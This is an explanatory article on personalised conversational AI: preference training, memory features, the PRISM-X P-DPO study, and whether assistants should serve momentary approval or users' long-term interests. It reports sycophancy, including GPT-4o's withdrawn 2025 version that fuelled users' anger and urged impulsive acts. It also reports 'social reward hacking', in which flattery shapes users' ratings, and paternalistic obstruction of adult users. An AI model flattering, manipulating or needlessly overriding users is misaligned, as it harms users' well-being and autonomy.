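# User satisfaction and long-term interests in personalised conversational AI

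## How conversational systems learn what each user likes

A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply roughly one word at a time, choosing each word according to how likely it is to follow the preceding text. Personalisation means adapting those replies to what the system knows or infers about one user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe this as making the probability of the next word depend on who is in the conversation as well as on the preceding text. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers.

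Developers train one shared model on the preferences of many people, and the product then adapts that model's replies to each user. Hundreds of millions of people now use products that work this way.

### Training on human preferences

A model that has only had its first round of training, on very large amounts of text, can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good replies, and then on preferences, which they collect by asking people to compare replies. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries each wrote a prompt, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). When a person gave different scores to two replies to the same prompt, those replies form a pair, with the higher-scored one marked as preferred.

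Developers use many such pairs to train a preference model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the model until the preferred reply in each pair tends to score higher. The preference model can then score new replies in place of human raters, which makes the last step practical. In that step, called preference fine-tuning, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model.

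Companies train conversational models on several scores combined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists scores for whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and for whether users like them. The weight OpenAI gives each score shapes the model's behaviour.

The result is one set of habits for everyone, roughly an average of what the raters wanted. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about gene editing. One user wants efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects, while another prefers a comparison to a smart eraser for mistakes in DNA. A reply halfway between the two doesn't suit either user very well.

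The people whose preferences are averaged can also be unrepresentative. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) found that projects of this kind typically relied on fewer than 100 paid crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data. The paper called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argued that developers were already personalising their models, but to the wrong people.

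### Three routes to personalisation

*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) identifies three main directions in research on adapting models to individual users: putting information about the user in the prompt, building memory systems, and training on preferences.

The simplest method is a user profile, a stored description that the model receives along with the user's message. ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" let people supply this information themselves. A profile can also come from a questionnaire. Participants in a five-day Google DeepMind experiment filled in a long survey about their lives and personalities (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). A language model then turned the answers into prose, so that a score of four out of five on one scale became "often stays on task". The chatbot received this summary before each conversation.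 This method doesn't change the model itself, so deleting the profile restores the generic assistant.

Memory carries information over from earlier conversations. In another arm of the same experiment, the chatbot started with no survey information and instead received a summary of the participant's previous sessions, which the researchers regenerated at the end of each day. Commercial versions have become more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. The system wrote a note mainly when it received a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that picks up details from past chats without any request. The 2026 version also revises those details as time passes, so the trip is described in the past tense once it is over.

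The third route is to train on each user's own ratings. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave each participant a learned code, a short block of numbers that the software places in front of the prompt. Training adjusted the codes and the shared model together until the replies matched what each person had rated highly. The main attraction of such a code is that it can capture tastes the user has never put into words, but it is hard for the user to read or correct. A user who has not rated anything gets a generic code. This method also requires more work from the provider than a paragraph of text does. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning a more "heavyweight" way for users to influence a model.

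Deployed products mostly use the first two routes, often in combination, since stored memories usually reach the model as text in the prompt. Kirk and colleagues describe the typical commercial method as placing user context in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all quickly adopted persistent memory. Products can also draw on more information than before. Claude now shares one memory between its chat and its task-running tool, Cowork, according to McNeal (2026) in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*. Google's search engine can use a user's Wallet and Drive if the user opts in, according to Stein (2026) in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Users can now see some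 of this information. Campbell (2026), in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, describes a control that lets them view and change Gemini's memory.

Training on a single user's ratings remains largely a research method, but products do use ratings to train shared models. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to the scores that trained its shared model. When ratings are used this way, a user's thumbs-up affects the replies other users get as well as their own.

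### A student and an assistant

Suppose a student starting a chemistry course asks an assistant to coach them with hints, questions and checks of their working, but not to give solutions. The assistant does this. By the middle of term, deadlines have piled up and the student asks more and more often for the finished answer. When the assistant supplies it, the student clicks thumbs-up. Replies that still coach get a thumbs-down or no reaction.

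The student's satisfaction, meaning approval of a reply or a conversation at the time, is high and rising. Ratings, choices between replies and thumbs-up clicks all measure satisfaction, and preference training uses such measures. Long-term alignment means behaviour that serves a user's interests and considered values over weeks or years, within fair limits set by the interests of others. If the student wanted to understand chemistry, or has to sit an exam without the assistant, the assistant's finished answers may be doing harm that ratings don't measure. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that many educators feared this kind of over-reliance, but they had no measurements of it.

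What the student wants has also changed. This is called preference drift, a change over time in what a user wants, whatever its cause. What the assistant should do depends a good deal on the cause. The student may have switched degrees and sensibly need only a pass in chemistry, or may be tired and would be dismayed in June to look back at the term. Or the easy supply of answers may itself have weakened the student's wish to be coached. The ratings look the same in all three cases. Researchers worried about the third possibility with an older technology, recommender systems, which pick videos or products. Akbulut and colleagues cite a line of work that found these systems can shape people's preferences when they were supposed to adapt to them.

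The method of personalisation also affects whether the system keeps to the student's original goal. If the student asked for coaching in a profile written in the first week, that request stays in place. A memory that updates itself may record that the student prefers full solutions. Training on the student's ratings would make full solutions more likely without any record that the goal had changed.

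The student's arrangement can also harm classmates, some of whom do the work themselves, if the teacher grades on a curve or sets the pace of the course by the homework that comes in. The classmates never had a say in the arrangement. Ziems and colleagues use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people affected by a system they don't use, and give the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model.

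System goals are the aims a provider builds in besides pleasing the user, such as accuracy, safety, protection of others and revenue. These goals can conflict when a student depends on the assistant for homework. The student comes back every evening and keeps paying, but the provider may also want to sell to schools, which have little reason to buy an assistant that does students' homework.

If the student pastes in a muddled solution and the assistant calls it excellent, the assistant is being sycophantic, which means giving agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. Sycophancy can go well beyond flattery. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of its GPT-4o model within days because, among other things, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Giving a correct answer on request is not sycophantic,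 even when it is bad for the student, so a provider that eliminated sycophancy would still have to decide how its assistant should handle requests for homework answers.

### Where the debate came from

Much of the current discussion goes back to two papers by Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale. When they released the preprint in 2023, no major public chatbot adapted to individual users. They expected that to change, since search engines, news feeds and online shops had all become personalised, and they wanted a policy discussion to start before the products arrived. By the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the revised article in April 2024, ChatGPT had already begun to retain information about users between conversations.

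There is a strong case for personalisation. A system with information about its user needs fewer prompts to reach a useful answer, and the user doesn't have to keep explaining the same situation. A tutor can start from what a pupil already understands, and a legal assistant can apply the law of the right country. In OpenAI's own demonstration, ChatGPT was asked what an underwater photographer needs for automatic flash. The version without memory gave a generic checklist and left the user to check compatibility, while the version with memory recalled the user's camera and named the part.

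Personalisation could also make assistants more respectful and inclusive. Kirk and colleagues mention an earlier system that put Western customs first when somebody asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised assistant could start from the user's own culture. It could cope better with dialects, creoles and the needs of disabled users, and cheap tutoring might narrow the gap between families who can pay for lessons and those who cannot. Users would also gain some control over a technology whose values a small number of developers and crowdworkers had set. Kirk and colleagues add that people gain this autonomy only if their data is collected with proper protections.

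Many of the risks come from the same mechanisms as the benefits. A more useful assistant is easier to depend on, and a provider could exploit that dependence much as social media companies maximise the time users spend on their platforms. A more empathetic assistant encourages users to become attached and disclose secrets. Adapting to a person's values can reinforce that person's biases, which could deepen political division across a whole society. Other risks include profiling, loss of privacy, the unpaid effort of giving feedback, unequal access, fraud, job losses and environmental costs. Kirk and colleagues add that profiling is more likely when a system infers traits silently, whereas explicit ratings do more to reinforce a user's existing selection of views.

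They did not rank these effects by probability or severity, and could hardly have done so, because they drew largely on research into social media, recommender systems and non-personalised language models. Their list is best read as a set of effects to test for. In a later study, Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people through five days of conversations and found that growing closeness to the chatbot was due more to repeated use than to personalisation.

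To keep the benefits and contain the risks, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules:

- **Tier One** holds immutable restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them.
- **Tier Two** holds optional rules, which either the model provider or the company building an application on the model may set. They can forbid something, or they can require something, for example that the assistant present several viewpoints on a contentious question.
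- **Tier Three** belongs to the user, who can tailor whatever the first two tiers leave open.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. If the provider blocks instructions for making bombs, users cannot turn them back on in their settings. The 2024 article keeps this structure but presents it as nested limits, with the law outermost and each organisation's policies inside it. Users can personalise freely within these limits. Companies may set different limits, so one might permit jokes or political leanings that another prohibits. The article notes that this gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the top tier, since a restriction in a widely used model binds every application built on it, and calls this both an opportunity and a threat.

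The tiers settle some versions of the student's case. Providing finished homework is not illegal, so Tier One does not apply. Under Tier Two, a school that commissions its own tutoring application can forbid complete solutions to graded work, and the student cannot switch that rule off. With a general-purpose assistant and no such rule, the decision falls to the user at Tier Three. The framework is of little more help there, because it does not distinguish between the student who asked for coaching in the first week and the one who wants answers in the eighth. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged this limit and did not claim that personalised alignment necessarily gives people what they would reflectively endorse, meaning what they would still approve of after informed thought.

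## Why user satisfaction is not enough

Rules about who may decide how an assistant behaves do not settle what it should do for a student whose wishes in week eight contradict those of week one. The simplest policy would be to follow the latest ratings. The ethical argument against that policy has five steps, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Developers tune conversational systems to users' approval at the moment of the reply.
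2. That approval can diverge from a person's interests or considered values.
3. Repeated use makes the divergence matter.
4. A provider that shapes its users' choices owes them more than their approval.
5. Providers must therefore balance satisfaction against users' long-term interests, fairness to other people and transparency about what the system is doing.

### What training rewards

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), makes the claim about training most directly. It uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. Developers who train this way assume that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says most widely used AI systems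 are built on a similar assumption, that a system which follows human preferences will also follow human values. Researchers seldom state this assumption. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Developers rely on satisfaction partly because it is easier to measure than long-term benefit. A rater can compare two replies immediately, whereas regret or progress takes weeks to show and has many causes besides the assistant. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds that business incentives also encourage this reliance. Usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation, even when the user would be better off with less of it.

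It is too strong to say that developers train for approval alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that paid raters mostly judge whether a reply meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like for themselves. OpenAI also combines users' ratings with scores for correctness and safety.

A rater who checks a reply for truthfulness and a student who clicks thumbs-up both react to it soon after it appears, and neither knows how the student's exam went. Denton and colleagues make a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own replies against written principles. The principles replace some human ratings, but the method still mostly deals with isolated replies.

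### Where approval and interests part

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes three problems with revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from behaviour. People want things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted or give the near future far too much weight. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of which are malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to expect little and therefore want little. For example, a student who has been told for years that they are bad at science might settle for copied answers.

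The usual mathematics of preference learning makes such cases hard to detect. Developers commonly assume "Boltzmann rationality", under which the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its expected utility, meaning how much the person can expect to value the result. For two replies A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B), the assumption gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (U(A) − U(B)))

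where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the option with the higher utility. Suppose the student prefers the finished answer to a hint nine times out of ten. The ratio is 9, so with β set to 1 the finished answer comes out about 2.2 units more valuable to the student. The result is the same if the student was exhausted all nine times. The formula allows for random slips, but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, people also depart from their own aims in systematic ways.

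Gabriel gives a more general reason why we can't infer the student's goals from their ratings: many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour.

What users approve of can also differ from their considered values, which are distinct from their interests. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. One student may choose hints because they lead to better marks, while another may do so because they care about understanding the subject and would feel they had let themselves down by copying, even if their marks were fine.

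Approval is still a reasonable guide for some tasks. Anderson and colleagues accept it as a target for summarising, coding and looking things up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework as narrow tasks in which people can usually say how they would trade one good against another. A single score does limited harm in such tasks. But homework is a narrow task only if the aim is just to get it done. The same request can be a narrow task for one student and part of a long effort to learn for another, and the wording often won't show which it is.

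### What repetition adds

An assistant that completes one exercise for a student does little damage to their education. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a sensible reply once. Repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but ratings of individual replies would not show this.

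Denton and colleagues review research on effects of this kind and arrange it under four facets of well-being. For each they set the immediate value of using AI against the risks of long use:

| Facet of well-being | What the user gets now | What long use may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help across a gap in skills | Weaker critical thinking and recall, poorer learning, more uniform ideas |
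| Social health | Advice, practice for difficult conversations, company | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour, relief from negative feelings | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Room to explore who one is, more confidence | Less trust in one's own judgement, less sense of owning one's work |

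The first row shows the student's risk. Relying on AI in place of a skill the user ultimately needs can create a false sense of competence. Students who already plan and monitor their own learning may cope better, but many are still developing that ability, and heavy reliance on AI may weaken it.

The harm described so far comes from small effects adding up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a different mechanism, "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues such as flattery to shape a user's preferences and perceptions. This brings the system short-term rewards, like longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's psychological well-being. It can arise without anyone intending it, as a by-product of training for approval.

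In a long relationship with a user, the system can influence both the user's goals and their feedback, which makes ratings hard to interpret. Alignment researchers have usually assumed that a person's goals are fixed in advance and that feedback measures progress towards them. If the student's ratings rise between October and December, the assistant may have improved, or the student may have come to expect less of it as a teacher.

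In early 2025, Kirk and colleagues were largely making a forecast. They acknowledged that most people had no close relationship with an AI system and that much of the science came from single sessions. Denton and colleagues had more evidence, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after early gains in productivity. They also report that tutoring systems built before generative AI improved learning, and that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network. They do not treat model behaviour as the only cause of the harms. The evidence supports the claim that repeated use matters, but benefits can accumulate as well as harms, and ratings taken at the time are poor at distinguishing them.

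### What a provider owes its users

A chocolate shop may owe its customers little more than honest labels. An assistant's provider is in a different position because it decides how the assistant answers, learns from each reaction and may profit if customers find it hard to leave. Anderson and colleagues compare the role to that of a mentor, a therapist or a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy. They argue that we trust such people because they are willing to tell us things we don't want to hear.

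The comparison is only partly convincing. An adult user is not a child, and a client goes to a therapist expecting some challenge, while someone who asks a general assistant for a recipe has not agreed to this. The duty to challenge users is therefore strongest where a company sells its product as a tutor or coach, or where the user has asked to be challenged, as the student did in the first week. In other cases, the argument supports a more modest duty not to exploit or harm people.

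*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report most of whose contributors worked at Google, is similarly cautious. It holds that assistants should not harm users' well-being but takes no position on whether they should aim to raise it. It treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. For example, it favours the developer over the user if the developer manipulates users to serve its own goals, and the user over society if it helps the user dominate others. It can also favour society over the user, by restricting people's freedom too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security.

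In fairness to other people, assistants should be, in the report's phrase, "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. The report mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm others, as one common way to set the limit. Under this principle the student could skip the learning, but it isn't clear that they could push classmates down a grading curve with work they hadn't done. The report also warns against treating every such conflict as a sum of benefits and harms, since people have rights, such as privacy, that another person's convenience doesn't outweigh.

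Anderson and colleagues clarify what the provider has to balance by asking three questions about any such system. When does it measure success, at the end of the reply or weeks later? Whose interests does it serve? Should it only comply, or also challenge the user? They argue that today's training settles all three by default: success is what the user endorses at the end of the turn, effects on other people remain mostly invisible, and the assistant complies unless a safety rule prevents it. The same reasoning supports transparency, because once a provider gives weight to anything besides the user's approval, the user cannot know what the assistant is trying to achieve unless the provider discloses it.

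### What could replace satisfaction as the aim

Even if approval is not enough, it is unclear what should replace it. The smallest change would be to keep satisfying preferences but correct them for ignorance and poor reasoning. Gabriel describes an assistant that does what the user would want if they were rational and informed. Reflective endorsement is a similar standard.

On this view, the assistant should first make sure the student knows the relevant facts. They may not have noticed how much the exam counts, or that following a worked solution is easier than producing one. If the student would still choose finished answers knowing this, the assistant should supply them.

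However, ratings alone do not reveal what this better-informed student would want, so someone has to work it out. Gabriel adds that knowledge and sound reasoning are compatible with almost any goal, including a self-destructive one. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that this dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the harder problem that people's values sometimes simply change. A student may lose interest in chemistry without learning a new fact or correcting a mistake. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, so correcting for ignorance can't settle which to serve.

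A more ambitious aim is well-being, meaning whatever is good for the user. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and Gabriel and colleagues distinguish three main theories.

Hedonism equates well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. An assistant built on it would not automatically give the student the answer, because it would have to weigh the student's panic before the exam as well as their relief tonight. But if the student could get through the course on copied answers without ever feeling bad about it, the assistant would have no reason to coach them. Critics find this implausible, since an accomplishment seems to be worth more than the pleasure it brings. Pleasure is also hard to measure and compare between people. Gabriel and colleagues reply that this difficulty counts against hedonism mainly as a practical guide and has less bearing on whether the theory is true, but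 a developer needs a practical guide.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. The advice for the student depends on which desires count. Some versions prioritise desires about the shape of a whole life, such as becoming a pharmacist, over the wish to finish by ten o'clock. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, which again raises the problem of who works out what those desires are. Desire theories may also miss good things a person never thought to want, such as the love of chemistry that the student might have developed but had no desire for in October.

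Objective-list theories hold that certain things, typically including knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. An assistant that followed such a list would tend to coach the student even if the student had sincerely stopped caring. But the list may not give a single answer, since health is also a common entry, and a student who has barely slept for three nights may need rest more than another hint. Gabriel sees an advantage in this approach because most people accept that well-being has core elements, among them health, education, autonomy and social relationships. People can agree on the entries but weigh them differently, though, and somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and whether it may override what a person wants.

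No theory of the user's own well-being is enough to ensure fairness to others. As Gabriel points out, stealing may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to steal. Similarly, the student could benefit a great deal from work that cheats the rest of the class.

Autonomy is a different sort of aim because it concerns who makes the choice more than what they choose. Kirk and colleagues define it as the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. They treat it as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence (the experience of mastering something) and relatedness (the experience of belonging). The finished answer may give the student a shallow feeling of competence. An assistant that supports autonomy would remind the student that they had asked for coaching, briefly explain the likely downsides of each option, ask which they now want, and then do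 it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on this idea by proposing that a general assistant should meet society's standards for a good assistant instead of treating one person's preferences as its target. They say a good assistant treats its user's values as uncertain and does not try to optimise that person's life. It respects values that may take priority over an immediate request, allows those values to change, and takes account of other people. The standard varies with the role, which would support a school's ban on complete solutions in its own tutoring application. However, autonomy is a difficult standard to apply because nobody can reliably distinguish a legitimate change of mind from one that the system caused. The reminder could also become a form of pressure if the assistant repeats it every evening.

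In practice, these aims often lead to the same first step: finding out what the student wants from the course. They conflict if the student understands the consequences, is under no particular pressure and still asks for the answers. Informed preferences and autonomy then both favour providing the answers, at least where no classmate suffers. An objective list with knowledge near the top favours withholding them, but many people will object that an assistant has no right to do this.

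### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The first argument against it is that people usually know their own circumstances far better than a company that sees some of their messages. The student may have a sick parent or a job, and may have mentioned neither to the assistant. A system looking for signs of over-reliance could mistake a sensible decision to put chemistry last for a lapse. Even when adults choose badly, someone else would not necessarily choose better for them, and part of running one's own life is being free to make mistakes.

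Correction also has drawbacks for people who didn't need it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained for long-term well-being might seem intrusive or moralising, and that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. Users have already complained about assistants that flatter them and then about assistants that seem cold. Users also lose some privacy, because a company that wants to know how they are doing in six months has to track them until then.

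A system meant to promote a good life would also have to favour someone's idea of one. Gabriel and colleagues explain that well-being is difficult even to measure across cultures. People from different groups can give similar answers to a questionnaire while having different experiences, and an indicator such as household spending reflects what matters to some groups better than what matters to others. Denton and colleagues likewise describe standards of well-being as varied and dependent on culture. Suppose the student's family regards a quick qualification and a steady income as a duty to younger siblings. An assistant that urges the student to love the subject for its own sake would be taking sides in a disagreement that it has no authority to settle.

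The objection is strongest when a company does the correcting. People can usually challenge a doctor or teacher who oversteps in person, and each doctor or teacher affects a limited number of people. A change to a popular assistant applies one firm's view of the good life to an enormous number of people at once, and the firm has money at stake. The history of recommender systems gives reason for suspicion. Denton and colleagues recount how platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", then mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. A company could measure well-being the same way, and users might find it harder to object to a product that keeps them coming back if the company says this is for their own good.

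### Choice, reasons and override

One reply is that leaving things as they are isn't neutral. Training for quick approval already influences what people ask for and how they judge the answers, and they aren't told about it. Respect for people's judgement also gives little support to a system that learns from their clicks but ignores their plans, since the student's plan in week one was a judgement too. This reply shows that providers cannot avoid influencing their users, but not that they may choose the direction of that influence.

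Anderson and colleagues therefore rely on consent. They leave the ordinary assistant in place and ask providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that serves long-term well-being. Users would have to switch this mode on and would choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach. When the assistant pushes back, it would give a short reason based on the user's own stated goals or on the evidence, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. For example, if a student chose coaching in September and asked for a full solution in November, the assistant might reply with one sentence about the exam, then give the solution if the student asked again.

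This answers much of the objection. The student chooses the standard, so the company doesn't need a theory of the good life to apply it. The student can use the reason to check whether the assistant has misunderstood the situation, and can override it if so, so a mistake wastes only a few seconds.

The coaching mode works less well for people who never switch it on. If Denton and colleagues are right that self-regulated learners are better placed to avoid the harms, the students most likely to choose a coach may be the ones who need it least. If students can override the mode with one click, they will do so when they are tired, but if overriding it takes a long argument, the assistant is again obstructing an adult. A student's consent in September also doesn't prove that what they wanted then should take priority over what they want later.

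Anderson and colleagues concede that opt-in design does not remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and the framing of choices still steer people. Whoever sets the default decides for everyone who never opens the settings. The name of a setting matters too, since few people would feel entirely free to turn off something called "well-being mode". Anderson and colleagues want these choices audited, but an auditor would need a standard for how much steering is too much and in which direction, which reopens the dispute about well-being.

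Gabriel and colleagues would refer such questions to a fair public process, in which people who disagree about values settle on principles they can all accept. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that without collectively chosen principles, some people would impose their views on others. A public process is a better source of authority than a product team, although its majority can also overrule people whose lives it doesn't understand.

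The student's classmates need such a process more than the student does. Letting people opt in, giving them reasons and letting them override the assistant protects them from paternalistic interference. But the classmates object to what the assistant does to them, and the student cannot consent to that on their behalf.

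## Choosing which feedback to learn from

Developers have to train systems on reactions they can collect now, long before they can see outcomes such as a student's exam results. A feedback signal is any measure of user reaction that developers use to train or adjust a system. Each signal captures something useful but can also reward unwanted behaviour.

| Signal | What it captures | What it can reward by accident |
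|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Reactions of users who choose to click | Agreement and reassurance |
| Choices between replies | Which answer to the same prompt a person likes better | Length, and sometimes position on the screen |
| Ratings on a scale | How much better one reply or conversation seems than another | Flattery and friendliness, along with useful detail |
| Time spent and messages sent | Interest, need or habit | Conversations that drag on because the user is confused or lonely |
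| Stated wishes | Aims the user can put into words | Literal obedience to a vague or outdated request |

In the chemistry student's case, clicks and choices both favour the finished answer. Time spent might favour hints, because working through a problem takes longer than copying a solution, but it would favour confusing hints just as much. The only signal related to learning is the student's request for coaching, which was made in week one and may be out of date.

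These signals often disagree. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues checked whether different signals gave the same favourite among four models. Ratings agreed with the price a person would pay in 72.3% of cases. Explicit judgements agreed with behaviour, such as which model the person wrote to first or how much they wrote, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Engagement is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. But explicit answers weren't fully consistent either, as people ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time.

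Stated wishes can also conflict with ratings. People often say they want AI to be truthful, but they may not enjoy it when it is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions told to flatter the user mildly or strongly, and a baseline with no special instructions. On factual questions where a user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

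The researchers then randomly assigned about 400 people to one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable and sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Participants also had little chance to notice the objective version's main strength, because their tasks didn't involve checking facts.

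### Training on one person's choices

The personalised model in PRISM-X learned from ratings through an objective called P-DPO, a personal version of direct preference optimisation. Training adjusts the model and each user's learned code to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = −average of ( α × log σ(M(u)) + (1 − α) × log σ(M(u₀)) )

M(u) = β × ( log( π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

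The terms have the following meanings:

- **x, y₁ and y₂** are a prompt, the reply the person preferred and the reply they liked less.
- **u** is the code for that person, and **u₀** is a generic code for anyone who has given no ratings.
- **π(y | x, u)** is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x when it also receives the code u. **π₀(y | x)** is the probability under the original model. A ratio above 1 means that training has made the reply more likely.
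- **M** is the margin by which training has favoured the preferred reply over the other one.
- **σ**, the logistic function, turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that the person prefers y₁. The logarithm and the minus sign make the loss large when this prediction is badly wrong.
- **β** controls how far the model moves from the original.
- **α**, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the person's own code and the generic one.

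Suppose the student prefers a finished answer to a hint, and training doubles the probability of the finished answer and halves that of the hint. With β set to 1, the ratios of 2 and ½ give a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, and a predicted probability of 0.8. An unchanged model would give 0.5, so the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22. With β set to 0.1, the same change gives a prediction of only 0.53, so the loss can still fall a lot if the model moves further. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started.

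If α were 1, training would never update the generic code and newcomers would get little benefit, while at 0 every rating would go towards the generic code and nobody would have a personal one. Each personal code is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the system can apply what it learns from some people to others.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether y₁ was true or did the person any good.

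### Four models, two years later

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people would prefer a model trained on their own ratings. Researchers often test personalisation methods on language models that simulate users, but this study used real people. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries returned to compare four models, about two years after giving their preferences for the original dataset. Most reported that their stated preferences had barely changed.

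Three of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One was the generic version, another was trained further on all participants' pooled ratings, and the third used P-DPO with a code for each participant. The fourth model received a written description of the participant in its prompt. It was either the 8-billion-parameter model or a larger one, and the description gave either basic demographic facts or a fuller summary of the person's preferences.

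Participants did not know which model was which. They discussed four subjects: anything they liked, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote one opening prompt, saw four replies and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them out of 100 and giving the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

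| Model | Chosen on first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings (P-DPO) | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped, but training on each person's own ratings added little. The personalised model scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the model trained on pooled ratings. Its lead on first replies fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. After the full conversation, people did not reliably rank either model first more often than the other.

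Kirk and colleagues suggest that people from very different backgrounds may share many preferences about how an assistant should reply. Alternatively, participants may have returned to the same kinds of topics as before, and the pooled model could have learned what people who ask about a given topic tend to like, without any information about who was asking. Either way, a builder who lacks the resources to train on each person's feedback may get most of the immediate benefit from a varied pool of raters. The average could still hide a minority for whom personal training matters a good deal.

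The poor result for descriptions in the prompt is weak evidence about the memory features of ChatGPT or Gemini, because the researchers used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts. Those models also wrote the shortest replies, and reply length turned out to matter.

### What the ratings rewarded

The models with a description in the prompt averaged 262 characters in their first replies, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two fine-tuned models. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. The fine-tuned models wrote the longest replies even though the researchers had asked for replies under 50 words when they collected the original ratings.

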